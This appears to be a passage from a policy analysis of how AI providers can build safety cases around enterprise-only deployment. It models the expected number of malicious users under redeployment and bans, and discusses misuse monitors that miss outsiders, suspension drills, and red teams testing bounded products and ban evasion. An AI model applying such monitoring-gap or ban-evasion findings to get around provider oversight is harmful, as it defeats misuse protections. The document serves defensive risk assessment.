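Monitoring for misuse may not detect redeployment. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes a system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. This could help Anthropic find dangerous requests from customers whose records it doesn't keep. But if a customer breaks an internal-use-only rule by giving access to thousands of outsiders who ask harmless questions, a monitor that looks only for dangerous requests could miss them until one of them makes a dangerous request.

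Past suspensions are useful evidence of whether a provider can cut off access, and so are drills, which Clymer and colleagues recommend before deployment. After the June 2026 directive, Anthropic disabled two models within hours, but it had to disable them for everyone. A provider might hesitate to do that over a suspected breach by one customer. It might also hesitate to suspend a large redeployer, since that would disconnect millions of people who had done nothing wrong. A drill should therefore include the decision to suspend as well as the technical steps.

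Someone also has to keep track of which accounts should be closed. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, studied the risks of giving outside evaluators access to closed AI models. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* reports that evaluators may keep access indefinitely after they stop needing it if there are no standard procedures for revoking and monitoring it. Customers differ from evaluators, but a customer's former employees could keep access in the same way. The claim also fails if a suspended customer can return, as FoloToy may have done.

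### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A provider has 200 enterprise customers, and each gives the model to 500 staff, so there are 100,000 end users. One person in a million would try to use the model to cause serious harm, a tenth of the rate in the bank example at the start. The expected number of malicious users is therefore 0.1.

Four of the customers then launch public apps with pass-through access, and each app has 5 million users. The provider still has 200 customers, but there are now 20.1 million end users, and the expected number of malicious users rises to 20.1.

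This increases a, the number of attempts in the risk formula. If attempts rise in proportion to the number of users, there are 201 times as many. To keep the added risk the same, the safeguards would have to make the assistant about 200 times less useful to each malicious user.

If the four apps are bounded products that stop 99% of the 20 malicious public users, 0.2 get through. Adding the 0.1 among the staff brings the total to 0.3.

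If the provider forbids redeployment instead, it has to rely on its customers to comply. Suppose each customer has a 99.5% chance of complying for a year, independently of the others. The chance that all 200 comply is 0.995^200, or 37%, so the chance of at least one breach is 63%. With 20 customers, it would be about 10%.

If a provider with 200 customers claimed in its safety case that no outsider had access, the claim would probably be false within a year, even though each customer was very likely to comply. The provider could still make a sound safety case if it expected breaches and showed that it would find them quickly.

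The effect of a breach depends on how many people gain access. If one customer shares its access with another company of 500 people, the expected number of malicious users rises by only 0.0005. If the customer launches a public app with 5 million users, the expected number rises by 5. If the provider finds the app and shuts it down after a month, the average over the year rises by about 0.4.

| Arrangement | End users | Expected malicious users not stopped |
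|---|---|---|
| Staff only, no breach | 100,000 | 0.1 |
| Four pass-through apps | 20.1 million | 20.1 |
| Four bounded products that stop 90% | 20.1 million | 2.1 |
| Four bounded products that stop 99% | 20.1 million | 0.3 |
| Redeployment banned, one public app for a whole year | 5.1 million | 5.1 |
| Redeployment banned, one public app for a month | 5.1 million during that month | 0.5, averaged over the year |

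### Which assumptions matter

The rate of malicious users is the least certain number, though it doesn't change how the arrangements compare. At one in 100,000, every figure in the last column would be ten times larger, and four pass-through apps would still be 201 times as risky as staff access. But the rate matters a lot for whether any arrangement stays below a fixed threshold.

The comparison depends on staff and the public having the same rate of malicious users. The rate for staff may be lower, as in the bank example. But staff at a security company or a laboratory have more of the skills needed to cause harm. If the staff rate were ten times the public's, staff access would account for 1 malicious user instead of 0.1, still far fewer than the 20 in the pass-through apps.

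For bounded products, the result depends mostly on what share of malicious users they stop. At 99.9%, the four apps add 0.02, and at 90% they add 2, a hundred times as much. They have to stop at least 99.5% for the public to add no more risk than the staff. A provider would need a lot of testing to tell 99% from 99.9%, and the test results would apply only until the customer changed the product or someone found a new way to get around its limits.

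When a ban covers many customers, small differences in compliance matter. Among 200 customers, raising each one's chance of complying from 99.5% to 99.9% would cut the chance of at least one breach from 63% to 18%. To reduce it to about 10%, each customer would need a 99.95% chance of complying. A provider would struggle to measure any of these compliance rates, since it would have to watch thousands of customers for a year and find every breach.

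The vendor could instead reduce the number of customers. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that a closed model may reduce the risk of misuse but can also limit how much defenders benefit and make that benefit depend on the vendor's private decisions. It describes OpenAI's Daybreak programme as a middle position.

Breaches at different customers may not be independent either. If many customers use the same faulty gateway software, one error could expose the model through all of them at once. In that case, the chance of at least one breach would be lower than 63%, but the expected number would still be one a year (200 × 0.5%), and breaches would tend to happen at the same time.

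The assumption most likely to mislead is that malicious users are spread evenly among the public. Someone who wants to cause harm will look for access rather than wait for their own bank to offer it. If anyone can sign up for one of the four apps, closing the other three might barely reduce the risk, because people excluded from those could use the open one. The first app open to everyone may therefore weaken the provider's argument more than all the others combined, even if it has only 10,000 users.

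The even spread also leaves out harmless users, who can add to the risk. Clymer and colleagues point out that a larger pool of users may find and share jailbreaks, which malicious users can then copy. An enthusiast who posts a jailbreak found in one app could help an attacker using another.

So the provider most needs to know whether any route lets the public send open-ended requests, how well the bounded products keep users within their limits, and how long a breach lasts. The total number of customers matters much less when redeployment is allowed. Another 200 customers with 500 staff each would add only 0.1 malicious users to the 20.1.

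### What redeployers add

Many redeployers have safeguards of their own, which the example so far leaves out. A redeployer may require a login and a payment card, filter requests for its own reasons, and employ moderators. As in the garden centre example, it may also be better able than the provider to judge an ambiguous request.

A redeployer is also easier to hold responsible than an anonymous user known only by an email address. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes granting access to the most capable systems according to need and organisational responsibility, with identity checks, logs and a way to revoke access. Every use would then be traceable to an accountable party, which for a redeployed model would normally be the customer.

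A provider could therefore argue that an enterprise-only restriction lowers the risk even though it doesn't limit the number of users. Suppose the provider's own filters stop 95% of malicious users. One of the 20 in the four public apps would then get through. If each app also stops half of the people the provider misses, the number falls to 0.5, so the same 20 million people would pose less risk as users of the apps than as direct customers of the provider.

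This argument is reasonable and may well be correct for some products. Misuse is probably less likely through a bank that checks identity documents before opening an account than through a provider's own free chatbot.

But the second filter helps only if it catches people the first one misses. If the app uses the provider's own moderation tool, the two filters will often fail on the same request, and the number may stay close to one. The redeployer might also switch off its filter when customers complain about refusals. As with bans, the benefit depends on the weakest app that offers the same capability, since someone the bank would catch can use an app that adds no filter.

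A safety case also has to compare the restriction with what the provider would otherwise do. If the provider would otherwise sell the model directly to the public, redeployers may add protection. If it would otherwise sell only to companies that keep the model to themselves, allowing redeployment adds 20 million users, and the redeployers' safeguards offset only part of the added risk.

### What a provider would have to measure

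A provider could test the claim that redeployers reduce dangerous use by counting how many users per million send requests that its classifiers flag as dangerous, both in customers' apps and in its own products. A lower rate in customers' apps would support the claim, provided that customers send a separate identifier for each user and their apps serve people similar to those who use the provider's products. A shopping assistant will receive fewer dangerous requests than a general chatbot even if the shop does nothing to stop them.

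A red team could then get itself banned from each large app and from a sample of small ones, and record how long it takes to return. This applies the example safety case's test of KYC measures to the companies that run them. The provider should use the shortest return time among apps that offer the same capability, and repeat the test when an app changes its sign-up process.

The same red team could try to get bounded products to answer the harmful requests that the provider uses to test its own assistant. The useful result is how much effort the team needed. If it gave up after two days, the provider would know little about what an attacker could do in two months.

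The provider also needs each customer to report how many end users it has, split into staff, users of bounded products and people with pass-through access. It should look for apps of any size that are open to everyone. It could also plant breaches to measure how long unauthorised access lasts, from the first outside user until the provider cuts it off.

This requires customers to share figures and allow tests, which ordinary contracts don't clearly oblige them to do, but the provider doesn't have to learn the names of 20 million people. A provider could make these terms a condition of redeploying its most dangerous capabilities and exempt customers who only want help with emails.

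A rule that customers may use the model only internally supports a safety case better than the other two rules that "enterprise-only" can describe. The provider can state how many people should have access and check that number against headcounts. Any public app is a breach in itself, as with Daybreak. The rule works best with a few dozen customers, because a provider with hundreds has to expect breaches and show that it can end them quickly.

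A bounded-product rule comes second. It can keep the risk nearly as low, but only if someone has tested each product against people trying to misuse it. Breaches are also harder to notice than under a ban, because the customer already has a public app and could add a free-text box to it.

A signature-only rule gives a safety case the least support. It can help the provider show that it has vetted its customers and has someone to hold responsible, but it does not support any claim about who the end users are or how many there are. A provider using this rule should write its safety case as if anyone could reach the model, and count its redeployers' safeguards only where it has measured them.
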